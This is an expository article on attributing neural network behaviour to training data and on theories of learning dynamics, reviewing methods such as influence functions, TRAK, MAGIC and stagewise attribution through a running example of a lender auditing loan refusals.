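For example, a lender might predict late payments with a single number, fitted by least squares to four borrowers who made 1, 2, 3 and 6 late payments. The best fit is the mean, 3. For the last borrower, the loss gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing her would lower the answer by 0.75. The mean without her is actually 2, so the true drop is 1. For a borrower just as far from the mean in a set of 400, the estimate would be off by only 0.25%.

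Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the dot product of two gradients. The inverse Hessian adjusts that product for the rest of the data. Removing one example makes little difference in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples constrain the parameters there. In directions where the loss is nearly flat, few other examples constrain them, so one loan can move them a long way. An unusual past borrower can therefore have a lot of influence just because nobody else in the data resembles her.

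The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex around it, neither of which is generally true of neural networks. The formula also uses only the final parameters, so it doesn't account for the order of the training examples. For large networks, researchers also have to approximate H⁻¹. They often use EK-FAC, which builds each layer's Hessian from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs.

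### Datamodels, TRAK and a common test

Datamodels, which Ilyas and others introduced in 2022, replace the calculus with experiments. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each one's output for the query, and fits a linear regression:

$$\hat f(w) = b + \sum_i \beta_i w_i$$

The coefficient βᵢ estimates how much including example i changes the output on average. Estimating it requires no assumptions about minima or convexity, but it takes a great many training runs. TRAK, from 2023, avoids most of these runs by treating the trained network as linear in its parameters, compressing each example's gradient with a random projection, and calculating the coefficients from the compressed gradients. It then averages the results over several models.

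Researchers now usually judge such methods by the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They draw random subsets of the training data, each missing a fixed share of the examples. For every subset, they train a model and measure its output on a query, often its loss, and they also ask the attribution method to predict that output. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left( [\hat f(w_i)]_{i=1}^n, \; [f(w_i)]_{i=1}^n \right)$$

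A score of 1 means the method ranked all the subsets correctly, and 0 is what guessing would score. Because only the order counts, a method could score 1 while predicting effects ten times too small. That would be a serious fault for an applicant near the cut-off, whose result depends on the size of the effect. Effects are also easier to predict for random subsets than for the ones an auditor cares about most, such as all the loans from one branch.

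By this test, methods from before 2025 did rather badly on single runs. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from the training data of a small image classifier, these methods scored 0.25. On a language model with two billion parameters, they did no better than guessing. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude. Some of the gap may exist because TRAK averages over models, while this test concerned only one.

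### Following the run that took place

To estimate a removal effect in the actual run, one can follow the missing update forward through everything that came after it. This is called unrolling. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, credit the basic formula to work by Hara and colleagues in 2019. Applied to an output f, it estimates the effect of leaving z out of the update at step s as

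$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta_s \, \nabla f(x; \theta_T)^\top \left[ \prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t) \right] \nabla \ell(z; \theta_s)$$

The last factor is the change that z made to the parameters. Each bracketed term carries this difference through one later update, using the Hessian of that step's batch, and the query's gradient at the end of training converts the remaining difference into a change in output. This formula removes z from only one training step. Removing it from the whole run means doing the same for every step that used it.

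Only one update, on B, comes after the update on A. Ignoring the update on B gives an estimated removal effect of −0.160, almost four times the true value of −0.042. Including it gives −0.027. The remaining error arises because the formula treats removing A as a tiny change, but it moves the parameters a fair distance.

Hara's formula assumes plain gradient descent. Under AdamW, removing an example also changes the size of later steps. The exact sum leaves this effect out of the example's entry, but an estimate of what removal would change has to include it. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a version that tracks the change through AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters. They tested both versions by leaving examples out of single updates and retraining. On an image classifier at a medium learning rate, the correlation between estimated and actual changes rose from 0.122 with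 Hara's formula to 0.511 with the AdamW version.

Most of the remaining error came from treating the removal as a small change. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of updates left. For a small model that reads digits, the corrected method's correlation fell from 0.786 at a learning rate of 0.00001 to 0.205 at 0.001.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to every example's weight. Earlier unrolling methods, such as the one Bae and colleagues published in 2024, approximated this derivative. MAGIC works backwards through training from the finished model. At each step it reloads the saved parameters and batch, records how much each example's weight affected the output through that update, and passes the gradient back to the step before. It then adds up these effects to get the full derivative. Each query needs a separate pass, so answering many queries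 takes a lot of compute.

"Exact" describes the derivative, which gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing data. MAGIC would also return −0.027 for example A. Ilyas and Engstrom accordingly found near-perfect scores when they removed 1% of the data and lower ones when they removed 20%.

| Method | Model and data | Data removed | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | Random 1% | 0.96 |
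| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| Unrolling, plain gradient descent | GPT-2, trained further on WikiText | One example from one update | 0.37–0.48 |
| Unrolling, AdamW | The same | The same | 0.73–0.84 |
| Unrolling, plain gradient descent | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuned on Alpaca | The same | 0.16–0.33 |
| Unrolling, AdamW | The same | The same | 0.28–0.67 |
| MAGIC, whole run | 86-million-parameter language model, from scratch | Random subsets | 0.17–0.22 |
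| MAGIC, 100-step windows | 152-million-parameter language model, from scratch | Random subsets | 0.86–0.99 |

(The ranges for unrolling cover three learning rates. Those rows rank single examples instead of subsets, so they are not directly comparable with the rest.)

The last two rows come from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. In the full run of the smaller model, the backward gradient grew by 0.4–0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps, that multiplied it by more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Clipping the gradient made the scores finite, but they predicted the results of retraining hardly better than chance. The test used only 12 subsets per run, so a moderate correlation remains possible, but one near 0.96 is very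 unlikely.

Ilyas and Engstrom warned that the method works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One of their workarounds is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then nothing can be attributed to the data used in those steps. Lee and colleagues' short windows are a stricter version of the same compromise. They started from saved checkpoints, attributed only the next 100 steps, and got good predictions before, during and after the model learned its arithmetic task. On the smaller model, a 400-step window scored −0.08, but its batches were also smaller, so the length may not be the only reason. The good scores within a run are impressive, but the rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other runs.

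A lender might be able to use MAGIC to reliably identify which loans in last month's fine-tuning changed an applicant's score, but the influence of the original training remains uncertain.

Lee and colleagues also found a case in which individual scores were a poor guide to the effect of a group. Worked examples of arithmetic had 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share among the most helpful 5% of blocks, and were just as common among the most harmful, so their average score was close to zero. An auditor adding up the scores might have concluded that the worked examples hardly mattered. But when Lee and colleagues deleted them all and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The worked examples shared the test's format, so some of the loss may have come from removing that format rather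 than the arithmetic.

### Skipping a stage of training

Engineers often train a model in stages. A lender might start with a network trained on national credit records, train it on its own customers, and then adjust it to a new product. Zhang and colleagues ask how the model's behaviour would have differed if the updates from one stage had not happened. Because the question is about a whole stage of training, the answer includes the effects of that stage's learning rate and other settings as well as its data.

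Their estimator, the AA-Score, is a form of unrolling for gradient descent with momentum. It begins with the change that step t made to the parameters θ and to the velocity v, the optimiser's running total of past gradients. It then carries both differences through each later update:

$$\delta\theta_{k+1} = \left(I - \eta_k (H_k + \lambda I)\right)\delta\theta_k - \eta_k \mu \, \delta v_k$$

$$\delta v_{k+1} = (H_k + \lambda I)\,\delta\theta_k + \mu \, \delta v_k$$

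Here μ is the strength of the momentum and λ that of the weight decay. Let E_t be the difference in the parameters that remains at the end. The score of a stage S is the sum over its steps:

$$\hat\tau_S = \nabla_\theta \gamma(x; \theta_K)^\top \sum_{t \in S} E_t$$

The function γ measures performance on the query x, for instance the log-probability of the correct answer. A positive score means the stage helped. E_t does not depend on the query, so an auditor could compute it once and use it for every applicant.

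Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

$$\text{error} \le \tfrac{1}{2} \, C D^2 e^{2 n \eta \Lambda}$$

D is the total size of the stage's updates, C depends on how quickly the gradients and curvature change, n is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training, η is the largest learning rate, and Λ measures how unstable training is. Because of the exponential, the method is well suited to a short, late fine-tuning stage but poorly suited to the first stage of a long run.

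Zhang and colleagues began with a digit reader that had never trained on a 4. They inserted a single 4 at step 30, and that step got the highest score for recognising 4s. The step's score for a 9 was slightly negative, which fits Ren's finding that an update on a 4 makes a network more likely to read a 9 as a 4. In another run, they mislabelled five batches, which got negative scores.

They then trained models in three stages on different data and compared the scores with retraining.

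| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity in online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These correlations are mostly higher than those of an earlier method that assumes plain gradient descent, but they measure something narrower than the LDS does. Each is calculated across many test inputs for one stage, so a high value means that the score identifies which photographs or comments that stage affected most. An applicant would want to know which stage affected her own result most, and a high correlation across applicants does not guarantee that the score identifies it. The retrained models also don't quite match what the estimator assumes, because they began each later stage with a fresh optimiser, while the estimator carries the old momentum forward.

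A test of spurious correlations came closer to an audit. In the celebrity photographs, gender is correlated with blonde hair, so a model can learn to use one to predict the other. Zhang and colleagues divided training into ten stages and scored each by its effect on predicting gender. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, and skipping the lowest-scoring one raised it by 0.086. The rise is more convincing because one would not expect shorter training alone to strengthen the association.

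The method works less well when the cause is spread across many batches of training data. Zhang and colleagues poisoned an image classifier's data with pictures designed to trigger a chosen answer. The scores clearly identified the poisoned batches when these pictures filled whole batches, but no longer separated bad batches from good ones when every batch contained a few. Mislabelled loans scattered through a lender's records would present the same difficulty. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues recommend methods that score individual examples. They also warn against treating a stage's score as proof of individual fault, because a stage reflects many people's decisions about data, labels and equipment.

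### Tracing a module to its data

Chen and colleagues ask which training data produced a particular part of a network. They start with a module whose function researchers already understand and write a probe, a function that measures how well the module does its job. Then they put the probe in place of the query's output in the influence formula and restrict everything to that module's parameters:

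$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\text{sub}} \ell(z)^\top \, \hat H_{\text{sub}}^{-1} \, \nabla_{\text{sub}} f_{\text{probe}}$$

A positive value means giving z more weight would strengthen the module. The method uses EK-FAC for the inverse Hessian, so the older approximation is still in use even though MAGIC predicts single runs better.

Their main subject is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, the head makes B more likely. They studied four small language models with 14 to 160 million parameters and scored all the data from the period in which the heads form. They then retrained the models in separate runs, either blocking the gradients of the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the data, or duplicating those examples. The heads formed later or more weakly with blocking and sooner with duplication.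 Doing the same to an equal number of random examples had almost no effect.

This is stronger support than a correlation, because the interventions changed the module in both directions. The influential texts also make sense, since they were repetitive material such as LaTeX, XML and even strings of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate similar patterns, and adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10–16%.

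However, the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples. They continued to develop even when Chen and colleagues blocked 95% of the data during the critical period. The examples mainly affected when the heads appeared. Chen and colleagues call the examples necessary for the circuit's development, which seems too strong given this result. The effect of removing examples also depends on when one measures it. Removing the repetitive texts had a large effect midway through training, but the effect had mostly disappeared by the end. If a lender's network learned to rely on postcodes in the same way, deleting the most influential loans might only delay the problem.

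Chen and colleagues inspected the top-scoring texts for larger models, with one and seven billion parameters, but did not retrain those models. The formula also measures only the data's direct effect on the module. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous word, but the formula leaves out how a text that mainly trained the earlier head helped the later one.

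Explaining a decision this way also requires showing that the module affected the decision. Chen and colleagues did this for a general ability, finding that strengthening the induction heads improved the models' use of earlier text and suppressing them made it worse, but they concede that the same data might have acted through some other route. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) moves closer to individual behaviour by studying how a chat model with three billion parameters refuses requests. It fits a simple linear rule that predicts the model's tendency to refuse from a few interpretable features of its internal state, then estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples shifted that rule. This connects training data to a policy that a person can read, but the attribution concerns the fitted rule, so it can explain a particular refusal only as well as the rule matches the model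 in that case.

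## The case for a theory of learning dynamics

Suppose an auditor has a complete account of why a network refused one loan application. Forty loans from a single branch produced most of the rise in the applicant's score, mainly through the network's last layer, and retraining without them would have led to an approval. The auditor still doesn't know why those forty loans had more effect than thousands of similar ones, or whether the lender will refuse the same applicant after retraining the network next month on slightly newer data. The refusal will probably recur if the branch's loans contain a strong pattern and networks reliably learn strong patterns first, but it may not if the loans had a large effect only because they happened to come near the end of the training run.

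The auditor needs general knowledge about training to tell these cases apart, and a record of one run can't provide it. Researchers in learning-dynamics theory are trying to develop that knowledge.

### Predicting, intervening and designing

Biderman and colleagues compare AI research to early aviation, when designers adjusted wings by trial and error because nobody had a theory of lift. Developers likewise train a model, find a fault and patch it. For example, DALL-E 2, an image generator, mostly drew white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model.

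Advocates of a theory of learning dynamics propose three signs that researchers are beginning to understand training. The first is being able to predict a property of a model from its training setup, preferably before the run begins. The second is being able to notice that a run is going wrong and correct it midway. The third, and hardest, is being able to choose a property in advance and design a training procedure that reliably produces it. A lender who could do all three would predict from the loan data that its network would count certain postcodes against applicants, adjust the data when a checkpoint showed this starting to happen, and eventually train networks that never do it.

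The exact sum over training events meets none of these tests, because nobody can compute it until the run is over. An estimated removal effect does better because it predicts the outcome of retraining, but only when the data is nearly the same and the procedure is otherwise identical.

Researchers have so far been most successful at predicting the loss. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to smaller training runs, that predict a large model's final loss from its size and the computing power used to train it. Laboratories use them to plan runs and to spot problems early. Researchers are much less able to design training that gives a model chosen properties. For example, developers might want an image generator to draw women in some profession as often as women really work in it. Matching that proportion in the training data is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method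 that achieves this result.

They regard these abilities as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. A developer could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training procedure by trying thousands of them, without knowing why either works.

Biderman and colleagues doubt the scientific value of auditing single decisions. They complain that commercial needs have pushed interpretability research toward compliance-style accounts of what finished models do. Their case for studying learning dynamics helps an auditor only indirectly, by showing how ignorance of training can spoil an explanation. For example, researchers once hoped to explain image classifiers through neurons that respond to a single class. Later work found that these neurons harm the network's performance and are left over from early training, so an auditor who cited one as the reason for a decision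 could have been wrong.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic that a theory will come soon. They call it "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects, and think five lines of research already point toward it. Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions. Others become simple when researchers treat them as infinitely large, much as the ideal gas law assumes an infinite number of particles but works for real gases. Simple empirical laws, including scaling laws, describe the performance of real models. Researchers have also worked out the effects of many training settings, so engineers can tune a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. Finally, different networks trained on different tasks often behave similarly.

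Part of the motivation for a theory of learning dynamics is regulation, because it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. A good theory would identify the variables that matter.

The work on infinitely wide networks bears directly on the trouble with Domingos's path kernel, in which the same past borrower has a different coefficient for every applicant. Such networks can train in two ways, depending on the scale of their weights at the start. In the "lazy" regime, each parameter barely moves, though all the small movements together change the output a lot. The gradients therefore stay almost the same throughout training. If the loss is the squared error and the steps are small, the trained network is

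$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i \, \nabla_\theta f_0(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_0(x_i)$$

where f₀ is the untrained network. The coefficient α for past borrower i is now the same for every applicant, and so is the measure of similarity. An auditor could publish one list of coefficients and use it to explain every decision.

Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to this regime, so a lender who adapts an existing model might be able to use such a list. But most networks, unlike lazy ones, develop new internal features. In this "rich" regime, neurons specialise in patterns in the data, and the similarity between two borrowers changes during training, so a single list of coefficients no longer works.

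### Why strong patterns come first

The best-understood solvable case is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear functions between them. It can represent only linear relationships between inputs and outputs, but *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) points out that adding a hidden layer dramatically changes the course of learning. This makes these networks useful for studying the effect of depth.

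Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli's *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) found formulas for how such networks learn. Suppose a lender's data contains several separate patterns that link applicants' details to outcomes. Each pattern has a strength s, a singular value of the table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Let a be the pattern's strength in the network so far, so that the network has fully learned the pattern when a equals s.

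With two layers, a is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining gap, s − a, multiplied by the other weight. If the two weights are equal, this gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

where the constant τ depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as the gap closes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, a different team from the one that tested MAGIC on language models, write the solution as

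$$a(t) = \frac{s \, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

with a₀ as the starting value. Setting a to half of s gives the time at which the network has learned half of the pattern:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

For two patterns that both start at 0.01, the results are:

| Share of the pattern learned | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47τ | 1.20τ |
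| 50% | 0.75τ | 2.30τ |
| 90% | 1.02τ | 3.40τ |

When the network has learned half of the strong pattern, it has learned only about 4% of the weak one. Depth causes this order. In a network with one layer, the growth rate depends only on the gap, and both patterns would be half learned at about 0.69τ. Starting closer to zero makes the difference larger. If a₀ is 0.001, the halfway points are 1.04τ and 3.45τ. Simon and colleagues report that greater depth, noisier batches and penalties on large weights also strengthen the bias toward strong patterns.

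Suppose the strong pattern concerns debt and the weak one concerns income from seasonal work. If the lender stops training at time τ, the network has learned 88% of the first and 7% of the second. Its decision about a seasonal worker will depend almost entirely on her debts. A trace would correctly attribute her refusal to the past loans that carry the debt pattern, but the formula also shows that debt dominated because training stopped before the network had learned much about seasonal work. It implies that a new run from a different small random start would produce the same fault, and that longer training would correct it.

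These predictions depend on strong assumptions. The inputs must be uncorrelated and have equal variance, the starting weights must be small, the learning rate must be low, and the weights must line up with the patterns in the data. A real lending network is also nonlinear, and its patterns interfere with each other.

Some qualitative evidence suggests that the lesson carries over. According to *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, deep linear networks reproduce several features of how children learn concepts, such as distinguishing broad categories before narrow ones. Biderman and colleagues describe research in which nonlinear networks learned the average of each class first, then correlations between features, and only later more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models' predictions follow the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. These findings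 help an auditor predict the likely order of learning, but not when a particular network learned a particular pattern.

### Forces between examples

The linear theory concerns whole patterns in the data. Ren's product of gap, similarity and normalisation starts at the other end, with the effect of one example on another. When a network assigns probabilities to several classes, the change in the log-probabilities for an observed input x_o after one update on example x_u is

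$$\Delta \log p(x_o) \approx -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x_o) \, \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u) \, \mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

With the usual classification loss, the gap G is the network's current probabilities for x_u minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The similarity K is a table of dot products between the two inputs' gradients, with a row and a column for each class.

Suppose a lender's network predicts whether a borrower will repay on time, repay late or default. It gave a past borrower probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and she defaulted. The gap between prediction and outcome is (0.6, 0.3, −0.9). The network currently gives a new applicant probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For simplicity, let K have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the learning rate be 0.1.

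The normalisation A subtracts the average of the gap, weighted by the applicant's own probabilities: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.39. That leaves (0.21, −0.09, −1.29), so her log-probabilities change by −0.021, 0.009 and 0.129. Her chance of default rises from 10% to about 11.4%. Her chance of repaying late also rises slightly, although the past borrower provided no evidence for it, only because the update lowered the logit for repaying on time by more. If she had started with a 90% chance of default and 5% for each of the other outcomes, the same update would have raised her chance of default only to about 91.2%.

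A trace of contributions would give the size of such an effect, and Ren's formula also shows which factor made it large. If a past loan had a large effect because of its gap, the network was badly wrong about that borrower, and the auditor should check her record for errors. If the effect was large because of high similarity, the auditor should ask whether the two people really are alike in ways that ought to matter.

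To extend this from one update to a whole training run, Ren also assumes that the ranking of similarities stays fairly stable, so an example that affects some inputs more than others early on will continue to do so. He tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits. After roughly the first 30 of 1,000 passes through the data, which were messy, the ranking was mostly stable, even though the overall size of the similarities changed a lot. The pairing of 4s with 9s that Ren saw after a single update built up as training continued, then gradually vanished toward the end, so someone who examined only the finished network would miss it.

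The gap changes much more than the similarity, which leads to Ren's most useful result for an auditor. He generated artificial data with three classes and known true probabilities for every label, then tracked a small network's predictions during training. Predictions for easy examples moved directly to the label, but when a label disagreed with the true probabilities, the prediction first moved toward those probabilities and then toward the wrong label.

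The decomposition explains this zigzag. Early in training, the network is wrong about almost everything, so the many correctly labelled neighbours have large gaps and together pull the prediction toward the true label. Once the network predicts the neighbours well, their gaps shrink and they stop pulling. The wrong label still has a large gap, so it has the most influence on the prediction for the rest of training.

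If a lender records a good borrower as a defaulter, the network may therefore predict her correctly halfway through training and wrongly at the end. By the same reasoning, her record keeps changing the network's predictions for similar applicants after most other records have little effect. This suggests that the lender could reduce the harm by stopping training earlier, and Ren notes that other researchers had already used early stopping to train image classifiers on unreliable labels. In small networks, then, the theory helps both to predict what training will do and to intervene in it. However, Ren's analysis ignores momentum, and his calculation over a full pass through the data treats the similarity and the normalisation as constant.

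### Influence that changes sign

Ren's rankings are stable, but the size of an influence could still vary. Lee and colleagues make the stronger claim that training on one example can improve a model's performance on another early in training and worsen it later.

One method measures influence at a checkpoint without the inverse Hessian, which is unreliable for a half-trained network. A sampling algorithm makes small random changes to the parameters, biased toward low loss and kept near the checkpoint. It records the losses on two examples, i and j, as it goes. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, then giving i more weight in training should lower the loss on j.

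Their prediction comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that covers models with many equally good parameter settings. In this theory, a model can switch abruptly from a simple solution U to a more complex solution V as the data accumulates. During the switch, the probability is divided between the two, in shares π_U and π_V. The covariance of the losses is then

$$\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j) = \pi_U \text{Cov}_U + \pi_V \text{Cov}_V + \pi_U \pi_V (\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

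where μ is the average loss on an example within one solution. The first two terms are the ordinary influence within each solution, and their signs can differ. The third term exists only during the transition. If moving from U to V lowers the loss on i by 1 and on j by 2, this term is 0.18 when the shares are 90% and 10%, and 0.5 when they are equal. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most. If V is better for i but worse for j, the term is negative and training on i harms j.

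Lee and colleagues first tested this on a two-layer linear network with 50 hidden units, which learned 15 features of eight living things. As the linear theory predicts, the network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning to separate animals from plants, training on the dog improved its performance on the sparrow, because both are animals. When it began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made its performance on the sparrow worse.

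The sampling method, an algebraic derivation and retraining without the dog all produced the same pattern. The sampling settings for the main comparison were chosen because they best matched the retraining results, which makes that agreement less impressive. The algebraic result is less open to this objection.

The most direct evidence on timing came from removing the dog for only 100 passes at a time. Removing it at around pass 3,000 most harmed what the network learned about the cat, while removing it at around pass 6,000 helped the most. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. An auditor who asked whether the dog helped the network learn about the cat would get opposite answers for the two periods.

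They then looked for similar changes in a language model with 14 million parameters. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but soon began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence among tokens that continue a repeated pattern began to change at about step 128, strengthened over the next 30,000 steps and then declined. Earlier research had found that induction heads follow a similar course. In a second model, which they trained themselves, the induction heads began to form just before the influence rose, so the influence scores marked the transition without giving advance warning of it.

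In an experimental test, they trained a transformer with three million parameters for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on repeated-pattern tokens by four for 500 steps, starting at different points in training. All runs had the same starting parameters and data order.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on the induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | Formed at around step 7,000 |
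| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Formed late or failed to form properly |
| 2,000–2,500 | Formed much as in the unmodified run, but stayed strong for longer |
| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

The influence scores from the unmodified run matched these results. Extra weight hurt when the scores showed interference between the tokens, and helped when they showed that the model was learning the pattern. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the same data had opposite effects at different times, as the theory predicts. But the experiment used one tiny model and one random start. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has fully connected the Bayesian theory to how optimisers train networks.

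Changes of sign matter to an auditor because a past loan's opposing effects can cancel in its total over the run, as they can in a layer's total. Lee and colleagues accept that the run total can still correctly describe the loan's overall effect. An auditor who has kept the exact decomposition's entries for separate steps can see both of the opposing effects, and theory helps identify which steps to examine.

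### Sudden progress inside a smooth curve

Engineers usually watch the average loss during training, which tends to fall smoothly. Kangaslahti and others (2026), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that these smooth curves hide sudden breakthroughs in particular skills. The breakthroughs become visible only when researchers split the loss by type of example.

For example, if a model acquires 200 equally important skills, each within 100 steps but at different times over a run of 20,000 steps, each breakthrough lowers the average by only 0.5% of the total improvement. The curve looks steady even though each skill improves abruptly. The jump was obvious in the grokking study, an extreme case, because the network had essentially one skill to learn.

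The average training loss of a lender's network could fall smoothly even if the network learns to judge self-employed applicants within a few hundred steps. Those steps might then explain most of a self-employed applicant's score. If the lender saved one checkpoint before them and the next one long after, an auditor relying on checkpoints would miss most of what happened. Lee and colleagues had this problem with their language model. Its public checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so they had to train a new model and save it every 100 steps.

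A lender could split the loss by type of applicant to learn when to save checkpoints more often. But someone has to choose the types in advance, and a breakthrough on a type nobody thought of would stay hidden in the average.

### Is training too complex to understand?

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, doubt that researchers will ever fully understand training. They accept that anyone with the code, settings and data has a perfect description of the process, so they argue that the persistent difficulty of understanding it can't come from a lack of access. They attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather.

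A small change in a system's starting point can greatly change the outcome. A standard example is the equation x → 4x(1 − x), which biologists have used as a simple model of population growth. Applying it ten times gives 0.530 when x starts at 0.51, but 0.996 when x starts at 0.52. For neural networks, Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which changing the distribution of the random starting weights determined whether training worked, and another in which such a change altered the test error by up to 12%. Engineers can rarely predict these effects and often choose the starting distribution by guesswork.

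Feedback is another difficulty. The gradient that determines how one weight changes depends on all the other weights, and each change alters the gradient. This makes it very hard to derive a usable formula for the weights of a realistic network, so researchers have to run experiments and generalise from the results. Stein and Raidl point out that such experiments often favour the conclusion their designers wanted, and that some findings have failed to replicate.

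The last property Stein and Raidl describe is sensitivity to the data and its order. They cite Koh and Liang's finding that an invisible change to one training image reversed a network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. Nobody could have foreseen this by looking at the image. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, since removing these properties would change how networks learn.

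The evidence for sensitivity to the starting point is weaker than the weather analogy suggests. Stein and Raidl concede that the studies they cite compare methods for choosing the starting weights, not the effects of tiny differences in individual weights. The linear theory also explains part of this sensitivity, because it predicts how the scale of the starting weights affects the order of learning.

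Their image example has a similar weakness. Koh and Liang found the harmful change with influence functions, a mathematical approximation of training that let them predict an effect they could not have predicted by inspecting the images.

Biderman and colleagues answer this general kind of scepticism by pointing to regularities that researchers have already found. Scaling laws predict the loss of large models even though training involves feedback and starts from random weights. Many models also show similar patterns in what they memorise and tend to learn simple things first. Physicists and geneticists successfully use statistics to study highly random processes, and Biderman and colleagues see no reason AI researchers can't do the same. They expect theories of training to be approximate and limited to particular domains, and would judge such theories by whether they guide expectations and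 interventions better than descriptions of finished models do.

This is a good answer to the claim that training is too complex for any theory. But Stein and Raidl make a narrower claim and allow that coarser descriptions may succeed. Their example is a predator-prey model, which describes the sizes of the two populations without following individual hunts. Simon and colleagues, who also aim at coarse statistics, think a theory that tracks individual parameters in practical systems is "all but hopeless".

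### From averages to one applicant

A scaling law could correctly predict the average loss of a lender's next network without providing any information about an individual applicant who disputes a refusal. Two networks with the same average loss can produce different decisions for applicants near the cut-off.

Research on memorisation has come closest to testing predictions about single cases. In 2023, Biderman and others asked whether someone could predict which passages a large language model would memorise, given the data and its order, without training the full model. They tried predicting this from smaller models and from partly trained copies of the large one. The partly trained copies gave better predictions, but neither method was good enough, and Biderman and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved. Memorising a passage is simpler than assessing a loan application, so a theory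 that could predict individual refusals is probably a long way off.

Theory can still help interpret an individual trace. Suppose an attribution method assigns an old loan a strong influence on an applicant's score late in training, although the network already predicted that loan almost perfectly. By Ren's formula, a plain gradient update on such a loan has very little effect, so the auditor would have good reason to suspect an error in the method or to look for momentum effects from earlier updates.

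Theory can also help an auditor judge whether a refusal would recur in another training run. If the refusal depends on a strong pattern that networks learn early, the auditor can expect other runs to produce it too. If it depends on a few mislabelled records that the network memorised near the end, a network trained for slightly less time might have approved the applicant. These expectations apply to types of cases, and only retraining can confirm them for one person. Stein and Raidl add that they know of no study that tests whether explanations of training phenomena hold up when the data or its order changes. Until such studies exist, an auditor who explains a refusal by a general law of training should also check that the law applies to the lender's own network.

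## Examining the finished model or building traceability in

When an applicant submits her form, the lender's software computes her score from the form and the network's final parameters, without using the training data. Two training runs that ended with the same parameters would produce the same score for every applicant, however much the runs differed. Some researchers therefore study only the finished model, which is also the only option if a lender bought its network from a supplier that kept no checkpoints. Others want to link decisions to training data, but would build that link into the model during training instead of reconstructing it afterwards.

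### Certifying how a network computes

Testing a model's answers is not enough to establish how it reaches them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were right every time, but the smallest group of hidden units that could carry the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

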